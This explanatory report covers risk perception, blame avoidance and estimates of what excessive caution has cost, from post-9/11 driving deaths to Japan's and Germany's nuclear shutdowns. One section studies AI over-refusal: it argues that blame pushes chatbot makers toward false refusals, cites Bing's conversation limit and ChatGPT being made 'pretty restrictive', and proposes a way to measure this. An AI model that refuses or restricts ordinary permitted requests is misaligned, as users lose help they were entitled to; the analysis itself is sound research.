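Experiments with real outcomes have produced conflicting results. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between lotteries that could give them real electric shocks, and estimated that they weighted the probabilities much as people had in earlier studies. *Money does not stink* compared real bad smells with losses of money that each participant considered equally unpleasant, and found that people paid less attention to the odds when gambling with smells. Unpleasant physical outcomes probably do make people less sensitive to probability to some extent. There is much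 less reason to think they nearly eliminate that sensitivity, which is what the $7 and $10 figures would suggest.

### Learning from experience

In all the experiments with imagined outcomes, the researchers told participants the odds. People usually have to learn about dangers from experience, which can reverse the bias.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 Israeli students choices between two options with small real payoffs. Half the students read a description of the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted. In one problem, which resembled deciding whether to buy insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took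 the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons.

The students who sampled had too little evidence. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button, and someone who draws seven times from a 10% risk has a 48% chance of never seeing it happen. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also influenced choices more than early ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

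Sampling error explains much of the gap, but some of it remains even when people see every outcome in its true proportion. Even then, people can overestimate the probability of the rare event when asked for a number and still choose as though it won't happen.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. A doctor has the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children, probably without seeing a seizure result.

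News reports nearly always describe cases in which a rare event happened, so they don't show how likely such events are. We would therefore expect people to be most afraid of dangers they know only from the news, and least afraid of those they encounter every day without being hurt.

### Dangers that people neglect

Riding without a seat belt is a good example of a risk people underestimate. Sunstein reports a study in which people learned that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. That is reasonable for one trip, but someone who takes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, and their chance of dying in an accident adds up to 1%.

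Sunstein thinks people sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and ignore the ones they consider safe. This is often reasonable for an individual but not for a government, because a risk of one in 500,000 will kill about 400 people if 200 million are exposed to it.

People also tend to think that bad things happen to others. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that students on average rated their own chances of misfortunes such as divorce or a heart attack as lower than their classmates'. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that most people's risk of a rare misfortune can be below average. If ten people in a hundred have a 50% chance of some disease and the other 90 have none, the average risk is 5%, and those 90 are right to say that theirs is lower. Some optimism of this kind is probably real, but studies that only compare people with the average exaggerate it.

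Unpleasant feelings can make people overestimate a danger, and pleasant ones can make them underestimate it, as in Sunstein's examples of alcohol, cigarettes and herbal cures. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, provokes little anger because nobody put it there. Sunstein describes experiments in which Peter Sandman and colleagues told people about equal risks from radon and from nuclear waste. People found the nuclear waste far more threatening. The difference was about as large as the effect of making the risk itself 4,000 times greater.

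### Is dread a mistake?

Sunstein and Slovic agree on most of these findings but interpret them differently. Slovic thinks ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they ask whether the people in danger agreed to it, whether they can control it, who benefits, and whether a single accident could ruin a whole region. A count of deaths leaves out these considerations. He thinks experts and the public should each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other".

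Slovic adds that even counting deaths involves a choice of values. In American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Whether the mines became safer depends on which measure one cares about, and expertise cannot settle that choice.

Sunstein agrees that governments should give extra weight to deaths that involve special suffering, and to risks that fall mainly on poor people. But he doubts that such values explain most disagreements. For example, people who are terrified of sharks differ from marine biologists because they are picturing the shark, not because they have a different theory of justice.

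The threshold rule from the start of this report helps separate the two positions. Consent, fairness and control are reasons to treat a given harm as worse, so they belong in C_M, the loss from a miss, but they don't justify ignoring p, the probability. Someone who thinks a death from nuclear waste is ten times as bad as a death from radon should pay ten times as much to prevent it, but should still care whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in a million. In Sandman's experiments, people responded the same way to those two chances of harm from nuclear waste. Slovic's values could account for the gap between nuclear waste and radon, but not for this insensitivity to a tenfold difference in probability.

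Sunstein's case is weaker where people have reason to doubt the stated probability. Residents who distrust the company that runs a waste site may set aside its risk estimate of one in a million because they think the true risk is higher. An experimenter would record this as neglect of probability. Sunstein also concedes that when nobody can assign a probability, it may be sensible to focus on the worst case. His argument is therefore most convincing for shark attacks and plane crashes, which have long records, and least convincing for new technologies.

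### How the public rates the risks of AI

AI is a new technology with no such record. The Pew Research Center published two large surveys on AI in 2025. The first compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts identified through AI conference programmes. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts, and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. In the second survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high.

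Unlike Lichtenstein's table, these figures include no true values to check the public's answers against, because the experts have no count of AI's future harms to consult. The experts also chose to work on AI, presumably because they like it, and the affect heuristic predicts that people who like a technology will play down its risks. Most of them use AI every day without disaster, and that kind of experience leads people to underweight rare events. The figures therefore can't show whether the public is too worried, the experts are too calm, or both.

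A person can also think a disaster very unlikely and still be more concerned than excited, so "concerned" can't be read as a probability. Similarly, a person can expect great benefits and still rate the risks as high. Surveys could provide better evidence of bias if they asked for forecasts that can eventually be checked against events. In Pew's first survey, which included one such forecast, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

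The public and the experts hardly differed on regulation. More than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI rather than too much, and more than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Because the much calmer experts also wanted rules, exaggerated fear alone is unlikely to explain the public's wish for them.

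## How does fear turn into restrictive rules?

Legislators, officials and company managers turn public fear into rules. They may do so even if they don't share the fear, because frightened people can vote them out, sue them or stop buying from them.

### Availability cascades

A fear can grow strong enough to make a government act through an availability cascade, in which public alarm creates more alarm. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes this as two processes that reinforce each other.

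In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt other people's beliefs about it. If two neighbours seem sure that a site is poisonous, a third may reasonably assume that they know something, and a fourth then sees three believers. In a reputational cascade, people with doubts keep quiet or agree aloud, because voicing doubt makes them look callous. This makes the belief seem more widely shared than it is, which persuades more people. The talk also makes the danger seem more likely through the availability heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind.

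Everyone in this chain can be acting reasonably, since someone who can't test the soil has good reason to listen to the neighbours. But the hundredth believer may have no more evidence than the second, and a false warning can spread the same way as a true one. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists, politicians, businesses and others who deliberately try to start cascades.

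Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal there. It then sold the land to the local school board for $1, and a school and more than 200 houses were later built. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local newspaper began printing frightening stories. Lois Gibbs, a housewife, learned of them in June 1978, went door to door, and became president of the homeowners' association.

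That August, the state health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. The other residents asked why their own health mattered less. Within weeks the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Scientists began to warn that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who said so in public risked fierce criticism.

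In May 1980, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. The study had no control group, and somebody had leaked it before outside scientists could review it. The same month, residents held two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

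Kuran and Sunstein think this money could have saved many more lives elsewhere. Tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and governments did little beyond issuing warnings. They also say nobody has proved that the contamination at Love Canal, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

Later research supports them on cancer and deaths. The state health department traced thousands of former residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) detected no difference in overall death rates between 1979 and 1996. The same team's *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009) counted 304 cancers among 5,052 people, about 5% fewer than expected. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above expectation, but the cases were so few that this could be chance. The study left out cancers diagnosed before 1979,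 and half the residents were 30 or younger when it began following them.

The doubt about whether there was any contamination is now harder to defend. Investigators found numerous chemicals in the air of basements near the canal, and residents who had lived closest to it had higher blood levels of two of those landfill chemicals. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found significantly more premature births than expected among children born there before the relocation.

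The law that came out of the scare also seems to have dealt with a real harm. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) studied births within five kilometres of Superfund sites in five large states. Living within two kilometres of a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20 to 25% higher risk of birth defects.

Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, argue that campaigns like Gibbs's do more good than harm because Congress seldom acts on environmental dangers without such pressure and could otherwise wait forever for scientific certainty. The findings on birth defects support them on Superfund. But Wilson and Fuchs picked cases that fit their argument, and Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge doing the same. The two sets of cases show that a cascade can form around a real danger or a trivial one, but not how often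 each happens.

### Blame avoidance

Officials may respond to a cascade without believing the claims behind it. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumours of a bomb or missile spread quickly. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials doubted the rumours but took them seriously in public because a denial would have seemed callous.

The political scientist Kent Weaver had already proposed a general reason for such behaviour in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, find scapegoats or join whichever side is winning. Another political scientist, Christopher Hood, distinguishes "blame makers" from "blame takers", terms that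 Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) also use in their review. He says blame takers can protect themselves in advance by following a fixed procedure, so that critics have to attack the procedure, or by no longer offering a service that might go wrong.

This leads to over-restriction when the victims of a wrong approval are easier to find than the victims of a wrong refusal. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article from an American free-market group, makes this point about medicines. Newspapers can name some of the people killed by a harmful drug that a regulator approved, but when a regulator blocks a good drug, people die of the disease they already had, and their families never learn that a treatment could have saved them. The article says these dead lie in an "invisible graveyard".

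Suppose that blocking a harmless product and allowing a dangerous one would do the public equal harm. Under the threshold rule, an official should then block a product only if its chance of being dangerous is above 50%. But an official who gets ten times as much blame for allowing a dangerous product as for blocking a harmless one does best personally by blocking anything with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being dangerous. That official would block a product with a 20% chance of being dangerous, even though the public would be better off with it. This can happen even if the official estimates the danger correctly and doesn't accept the precautionary principle.

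### Are drug regulators too strict?

Researchers have tried to calculate where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should set its threshold for approving drugs. Approving an ineffective drug is a miss, and rejecting an effective one is a false alarm. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the error rate that would do patients the least total harm. They weighed the side effects of a useless drug against the harm of leaving the disease untreated, using national data on death and disability from each disease. They counted harm to patients both during and after the trial.

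For pancreatic cancer, the best error rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. A dying patient with no other treatment loses little by taking an ineffective drug, but a great deal if an effective one never becomes available. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient. An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), put the best rate at 16.6% for liver cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

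If fear of blame were the whole explanation, the standard should be too strict for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo offer another explanation, which is that medicine took its usual error rates from other industries, mainly manufacturing. Nobody chose them to suit a particular illness. A single error rate for all diseases will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, even if no official fears blame. Fear of blame might still explain why the rate has lasted so long for the deadliest diseases, but the calculation can't show that.

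The exact figures depend on the harm assigned to each error. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that every ineffective drug also has harmful side effects, which they describe as a worst case. With milder side effects, the best error rates would be higher. The standard might then no longer look too lenient for prostate cancer, and the finding for pancreatic cancer would be stronger.

The FDA also has four programmes that speed up decisions on drugs for serious conditions, for example by accepting indirect signs that a drug works. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions of these programmes to suggest that the statistical threshold is different.

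### After a widely reported death

Child protection is a better test of the effect of blame, because agencies have to respond both to deaths that make the news and to deaths that don't. Here a miss means leaving a child with dangerous parents, and a false alarm means taking a child from a safe home, which can also do lasting harm.

Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, searched the archives of 108 American local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and found 60 occasions when coverage of a child's death was unusually heavy. She compared the places where these deaths happened with places that had no such coverage. In the two years after a widely reported death, agencies made 19% more first-time removals of children under ten from their homes. Heath detected no reaction to deaths that received less coverage, although on average three children die of maltreatment in each state every month.

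An agency may learn about its own mistakes from a death whether or not a newspaper reports it. If agencies were reacting mainly to what they learned, they should also have responded to the deaths that got less coverage. Heath concludes that they respond mainly to scrutiny.

Heath found some evidence that the extra removals made children safer, although NCCPR's *Foster Care Panics*, a paper by an American campaign group, says there is no such evidence for surges of this kind. Hospital stays for injuries fell among children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor families, by about one for every six extra removals. Heath also estimated each child's risk from agency records and found that removals rose most among the 10% of children at highest risk and not at all among the 40% at lowest risk. Publicity seems to have made agencies act on cases they already had good reason to worry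 about.

It is harder to say whether they acted too often. Children who enter foster care stay for 21 months on average, so six removals for each hospital stay avoided add up to more than ten years of separation, though hospital stays are only the part of the abuse that researchers can easily count. The gap between Black and White children also grew, from about 34 to about 43 removals per 10,000 children, and differences in estimated risk did not explain the increase.

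Agencies may also be able to protect children without removing more of them. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children on either side of a cut-off above which agencies investigate by default. Children just above it had fewer injuries over the next two months, and the benefit seemed to come from the investigation rather than removal.

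### Defensive decisions

A lawsuit can add a financial cost to being blamed. People who fear being sued may make a defensive decision, which means choosing the option that will be easiest to justify afterwards over the one they think is best. In medicine, this usually means ordering another test, because a patient can sue over a disease the doctor missed but will seldom sue over a scan that found nothing.

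It is hard to know what doctors would do if nobody could sue them. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such a case in the US military. Members of the armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and so can anyone the military insurance scheme sends to a civilian hospital.

Base and civilian hospitals differ in more than whether soldiers can sue, so Frakes and Gruber measured the other differences using patients who could sue in either place, such as soldiers' families. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers had to use civilian ones, where they could sue.

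Doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care for patients who couldn't sue, and both methods gave about the same estimate. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The researchers found no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to hospital.

This is good evidence that liability causes some unnecessary care, because the law changed while the patients' illnesses stayed much the same. But the effect on total spending is small, and the results may not apply to all doctors. Military doctors are more likely to earn a fixed salary, so they may have less to gain from extra tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Doctors who can't be sued can still fear losing their reputations, and the study doesn't measure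 that fear.

### The ratchet

Blame also makes rules easier to add than to remove. An official who adds a safety measure after a disaster appears to be doing something. An official who later removes it will get the blame for the next disaster, even if the measure would not have prevented it. If no disaster happens for years, supporters can say the measure is working and critics can say it was never necessary, and the record is consistent with both claims.

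Airport screening in the United States shows how quickly fear can lead to new rules. After the crash of Flight 800, a White House commission took 45 days to propose extensive new antiterrorism measures, and most became law within another month. Kuran and Sunstein put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year. In 2000, investigators concluded that a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The commission had been wrong to fear a bomb on that flight, but the attacks of September 2001 showed that its broader concern about terrorism was justified.

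Rules can take much longer to remove than to introduce. In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required all passengers to take off their shoes from August 2006 and ended the general requirement only in July 2025, almost 19 years later. In the meantime, it had exempted young children, older people and members of its PreCheck programme.

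The rule lasted nineteen years, but that doesn't prove it outlived its purpose. The government said that better screening technology and other layers of security had made it unnecessary. If older scanners couldn't find explosives in a shoe, it was sensible to keep the rule until better ones arrived.

The ban on small knives is a clearer example of the ratchet. In March 2013, the TSA announced that it would allow them on board again so that its staff could concentrate on finding explosives. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan three months later. The flight attendants' objection was reasonable, since a small knife can injure the crew even if it can't bring down an aircraft. But the ban stayed in place even though the agency itself no longer thought it worthwhile.

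Some rules are repealed quickly. The TSA allowed small scissors back into cabins in 2005, and in 2007 it lifted a ban on ordinary cigarette lighters after little more than two years.

Heath's figures suggest something similar in child protection. In years without a widely reported death, removals fall by an average of 1.8%. If a 19% jump faded at that rate, it would take nearly ten years to disappear. Removals do come down, so this isn't a true ratchet, but they go up much faster.

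### Pressure to be permissive

Powerful interests can also keep restrictions too weak. Companies that sell a dangerous product know what a restriction would cost them, while the people who would benefit may each have little at stake and no organisation. For decades the US government subsidised tobacco farmers, which Kuran and Sunstein say undermined its own campaigns against smoking. Companies also start cascades. Kuran and Sunstein cite business groups that publicise a few enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

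Lack of money has a similar effect, because an agency with too few inspectors will miss dangers even if its staff are cautious. Weaver's theory also predicts inaction in some cases, because a politician can avoid blame by keeping a problem off the agenda.

Impatience can be just as effective when the people waiting are easy to see. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. These victims of delay were still alive to protest, and that year the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. Congress later tied the agency's funding to review deadlines. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data.

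Blame can also make police less restrictive. Heath cites studies in which police made fewer arrests after widely reported killings by officers. The visible victims in those cases were people whom the police had wrongly treated as dangerous. Whether blame leads to more or less restriction therefore depends on which error has victims the public can see.

### Do AI companies face the same pressure?

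Harmful help from a chatbot leaves a transcript that a journalist can print and a lawyer can take to court. A false refusal usually leaves only an annoyed user, who rewrites the question, tries another chatbot or gives up. A manager who approves a looser filter may have to personally defend that decision, but nobody will ask who was responsible for the questions a stricter filter left unanswered. Managers may also worry that a government will restrict the model itself, as happened with the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

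A company can restrict something before any rule requires it to. In 1989, an environmental group warned that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 of the young children exposed to it. The EPA's estimate was one in 111,000, but shoppers had already stopped buying apples. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market that year, before the government had banned it.

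There are two reasons to expect AI companies to behave differently from a drug regulator. First, the people they wrongly refuse are often paying customers who can leave for a competitor, while a regulator's patients have nowhere else to go. Second, a company doesn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. If a company worth $10 billion contributed to a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage, it could lose at most 1% of that amount. If it also bore the whole cost of its false refusals, the risk of disaster at which refusing became worthwhile would be about a hundred times higher for the company than for the public.

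The same company could therefore be too strict about small, embarrassing harms that people can easily trace to it and too lenient about enormous harms that fall mostly on strangers.

There is little direct evidence that blame causes over-refusal, and most of it comes from individual cases. In February 2023, the *New York Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced declarations of love for a reporter. The next day, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, saying that very long conversations could confuse the system. Users complained, and the company began raising the limit within a week.

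In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and said the company would relax the restrictions. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued OpenAI. Altman said the company had been restrictive because the issue was serious, and didn't mention the lawsuit.

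Altman's statement is direct evidence that a company knowingly accepted false alarms, but not that it did so to avoid blame. Both companies may have learned of a real fault and corrected it too strongly at first. Heath could separate learning from blame because she studied many deaths, some widely reported and some not. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking each model the same harmless questions every week and checking whether refusals rise more after incidents that reach the news than after equally serious ones known only to the company. Companies would have to disclose the incidents that never became public.

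## What has over-restriction cost outside AI?

Nobody keeps a record of people harmed by others' excessive caution, so researchers have to estimate the losses. They look for a moment when people or governments suddenly became more cautious, and compare what happened next with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, called the counterfactual. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate it.

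### Driving after September 11

The hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed 256 people on board four planes and thousands more on the ground. Americans then flew less, with passenger miles down 20% in October from a year earlier, 17% in November and 12% in December. Airlines resumed flights within days, so the drop was mostly people's own choice rather than the effect of a rule.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that many people who avoided flying after the September 11 attacks had driven instead, which is much more dangerous. In 2003, Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. They also calculated that attacks on the scale of September 11 would have to happen about once a month to make flying as risky as driving.

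Gigerenzer extended his three-month analysis in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) to 18 months in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Nobody records how many people drive because they are afraid to fly, so he looked for indirect evidence. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more than a year earlier. The increase was 2.8% in the last three months of 2001, stayed near 3% until the following September, and then fell to 0.5%. It was steepest on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips.

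Fatal crashes followed the same pattern. Each of the 12 months from October 2001 had more fatal crashes than the 1996–2000 average for that month, and most had more than the same month in any of those five years. Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes, from which he estimated 1,595 extra deaths.

The extra driving looks too small to explain all of those deaths. Americans drove about 2% more than expected from the earlier trend, and 2% of a normal year's road deaths is about 800, or about half of those deaths. The rest could have come from long, tiring trips by people who weren't used to them, or from something unrelated to flying.

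In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and existing trends and estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. Another version of their abstract gives 344 a month and about 2,170 in total. Both their analysis and Gigerenzer's show that deaths rose, but 327 a month comes to nearly 1,000 over three months, about three times the 340 or so that Gigerenzer's figures imply for October to December.

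Both analyses start from totals, which can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. A comment on the first analysis makes this objection in its title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. Gigerenzer calls his number an estimate because a non-experimental study can't rule out every other explanation.

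In a second case, bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, and Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months. But López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found no rise in fatal road accidents, because highway traffic fell too. Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards didn't switch to driving because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. Avoiding a dread risk kills people only if they do something more dangerous instead.

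Gigerenzer's estimate of the extra road deaths is six times the number of people who died on the planes. But to judge whether avoiding planes was a mistake, the extra road deaths should be compared with the deaths that people avoided by not flying, since the 256 people on the planes were already dead. The number of deaths avoided was close to zero because no more hijackings followed. Nobody could be sure of that in October 2001, but even a pessimist would have needed to expect an attack nearly every month to justify avoiding planes.

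### Airport screening

Congress also put federal employees in charge of screening passengers and required airports to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002. Airports introduced these measures at different times, which let the same three economists separate the effect of the screening from the effect of fear of terrorism. Fear would have reduced traffic at every airport, while inconvenience should have reduced it only where the new screening had begun.

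Blalock and colleagues report in a 2007 paper on airport security that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6% overall and by about 9% on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Federal screening of passengers had little effect on these numbers. They also roughly estimate that 129 people died on the road in the last quarter of 2002 because the new baggage checks led travellers to drive instead of fly.

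The figure for passengers is much firmer than the one for deaths, which depends on further assumptions about how many of the missing passengers drove instead and how far. The estimate of deaths also leaves out any that the screening prevented. If 129 deaths a quarter had continued, screening would have had to stop about two bombings of full airliners a year to save as many lives as were lost. That seems like a lot, but the deaths probably fell as passengers got used to the checks, and nobody knows how many bombers the checks deterred. The study therefore estimates the harm the rule did but doesn't show that the rule was an over-restriction.

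### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan had been getting about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power, but by May 2012 every reactor in the country was off. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel and raised their prices, and the government asked people to use less electricity.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. They found that cold weather became deadlier where prices rose more, presumably because people heated their homes less. In a 2019 version of their paper, later published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021, they estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If those cities were typical, that is about 1,100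 deaths a year nationwide.

In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) studied Japan's energy-saving campaigns instead and estimated that they caused nearly 7,710 deaths a year, mostly in hot weather. The government set each region a target for cutting summer electricity use. The targets ranged from zero in Okinawa, which has no nuclear power, to 15% around Tokyo in 2011. The government also advised people to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

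He and Tanaka compared deaths at similar temperatures in regions with different targets. Extreme temperatures killed more people where the target was higher, and the effect was largest in summer, when the campaigns were most intense. They also included deaths in the weeks after a hot spell, because heat may kill some people after a delay and others who would have died soon anyway.

The estimates of 1,100 and 7,710 deaths differ partly because a study of prices alone would miss deaths from electricity cuts prompted by publicity and social pressure. He and Tanaka estimate that these explain most of the fall in electricity use, and that higher prices explain only 10 to 30%. However, the larger estimate assumes that nothing else made heat deadlier in the regions with high targets, which included places the earthquake had badly disrupted.

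Part of the loss may also have come from a badly designed energy-saving campaign rather than from the shutdown itself. With the reactors off, Japan risked blackouts, which also kill people in a heatwave, so it had reason to save electricity. But the government might have protected old people better by telling them to keep their air conditioning on and asking offices and factories to save more.

Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping nuclear power had killed more people than the 2011 Fukushima accident. As with the hijacked planes, the relevant comparison is with the risk of another accident, because closing the other reactors couldn't undo the first. That risk was hard to judge at the time, since the meltdowns had just shown that Japan's safety regulation was inadequate. Inspecting every reactor was easy to defend, but the case for keeping them all off for years was weaker. Japan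 didn't restart the first reactor under new safety rules until August 2015.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

About 250,000 people in Germany protested against nuclear power in the weeks after Fukushima, although German reactors faced no tsunamis. The government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline almost at once and never reopened them. In May 2011, it decided to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) notes that no cost-benefit assessment supported the decision.

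Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the cost of closing Germany's reactors in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022). They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and how individual power plants ran, then used it to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society, by their estimate, of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this was the value of lives cut short by air pollution.

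Their 2020 working paper, which put the total higher, at $12 billion, shows how the calculation works. The closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard-coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year and valued each at $7.9 million, for a total of $8.7 billion. More expensive fuel added $1.6 billion and climate damage $1.8 billion. Against these costs, they counted $0.2 billion in benefits from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste.

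The number of deaths is the least certain part. It relies on estimates of the damage from each plant's emissions, which came largely from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign against coal power. When Jarvis and colleagues instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. They prefer the higher figure because the monitors covered fewer pollutants and the calculation counted only people living within 20 kilometres. Valuing a life at $3 million, as one international estimate does, also lowers the total considerably.

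The threshold rule can show whether such doubts matter. The working paper assumes the closures avoided 21 years of nuclear risk, and the highest estimate of the damage from Fukushima is $750 billion. On those figures, a phase-out costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year was worth it only if the chance of an accident that size over the 21 years was at least 10 to 25%. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that there is a 50% chance of a Fukushima-sized accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years is 1% at most.

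An accident in Germany might do more damage than the one at Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the fallout out to sea. But it would have to do about $7.5 trillion of damage, roughly twice Germany's annual economic output, to reach even the lowest break-even point. Someone with an extreme dislike of catastrophes could still choose the phase-out, a possibility acknowledged in the working paper.

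A better objection is that Germany had planned to close its reactors long before Fukushima. In 2000, an earlier government negotiated a plan to close them all by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended their lives when the accident happened. The 2011 decision was a drastic change from that extension, but compared with the older plan it mostly brought some closures forward, and several of the eight reactors would have shut within a few years anyway. Measured against the older plan, much of the estimated loss resulted from a policy that Germans had debated for decades rather than from sudden panic.

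The phase-out may also have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that Germany would otherwise have had 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity a year by the end of the period, their estimate of the net loss fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. In 2015, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can seldom trace a death from dirty air to a particular power station.

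### Warnings on antidepressants

Even a warning that people are free to ignore can restrict treatment if doctors and patients take it as advice to avoid the drug. In 2003, the FDA began warning that antidepressants might make some children suicidal. In its review of 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients, about 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the agency ordered a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to patients up to age 24. It wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely, not to stop treating them.

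In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Christine Lu and colleagues examined the records of 11 American health plans. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later figures depart from it. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below trend among adolescents and 24% below among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% above trend among adolescents, with a margin of error from 5 to 39%, and 34% above among young adults. Suicides did not detectably change.

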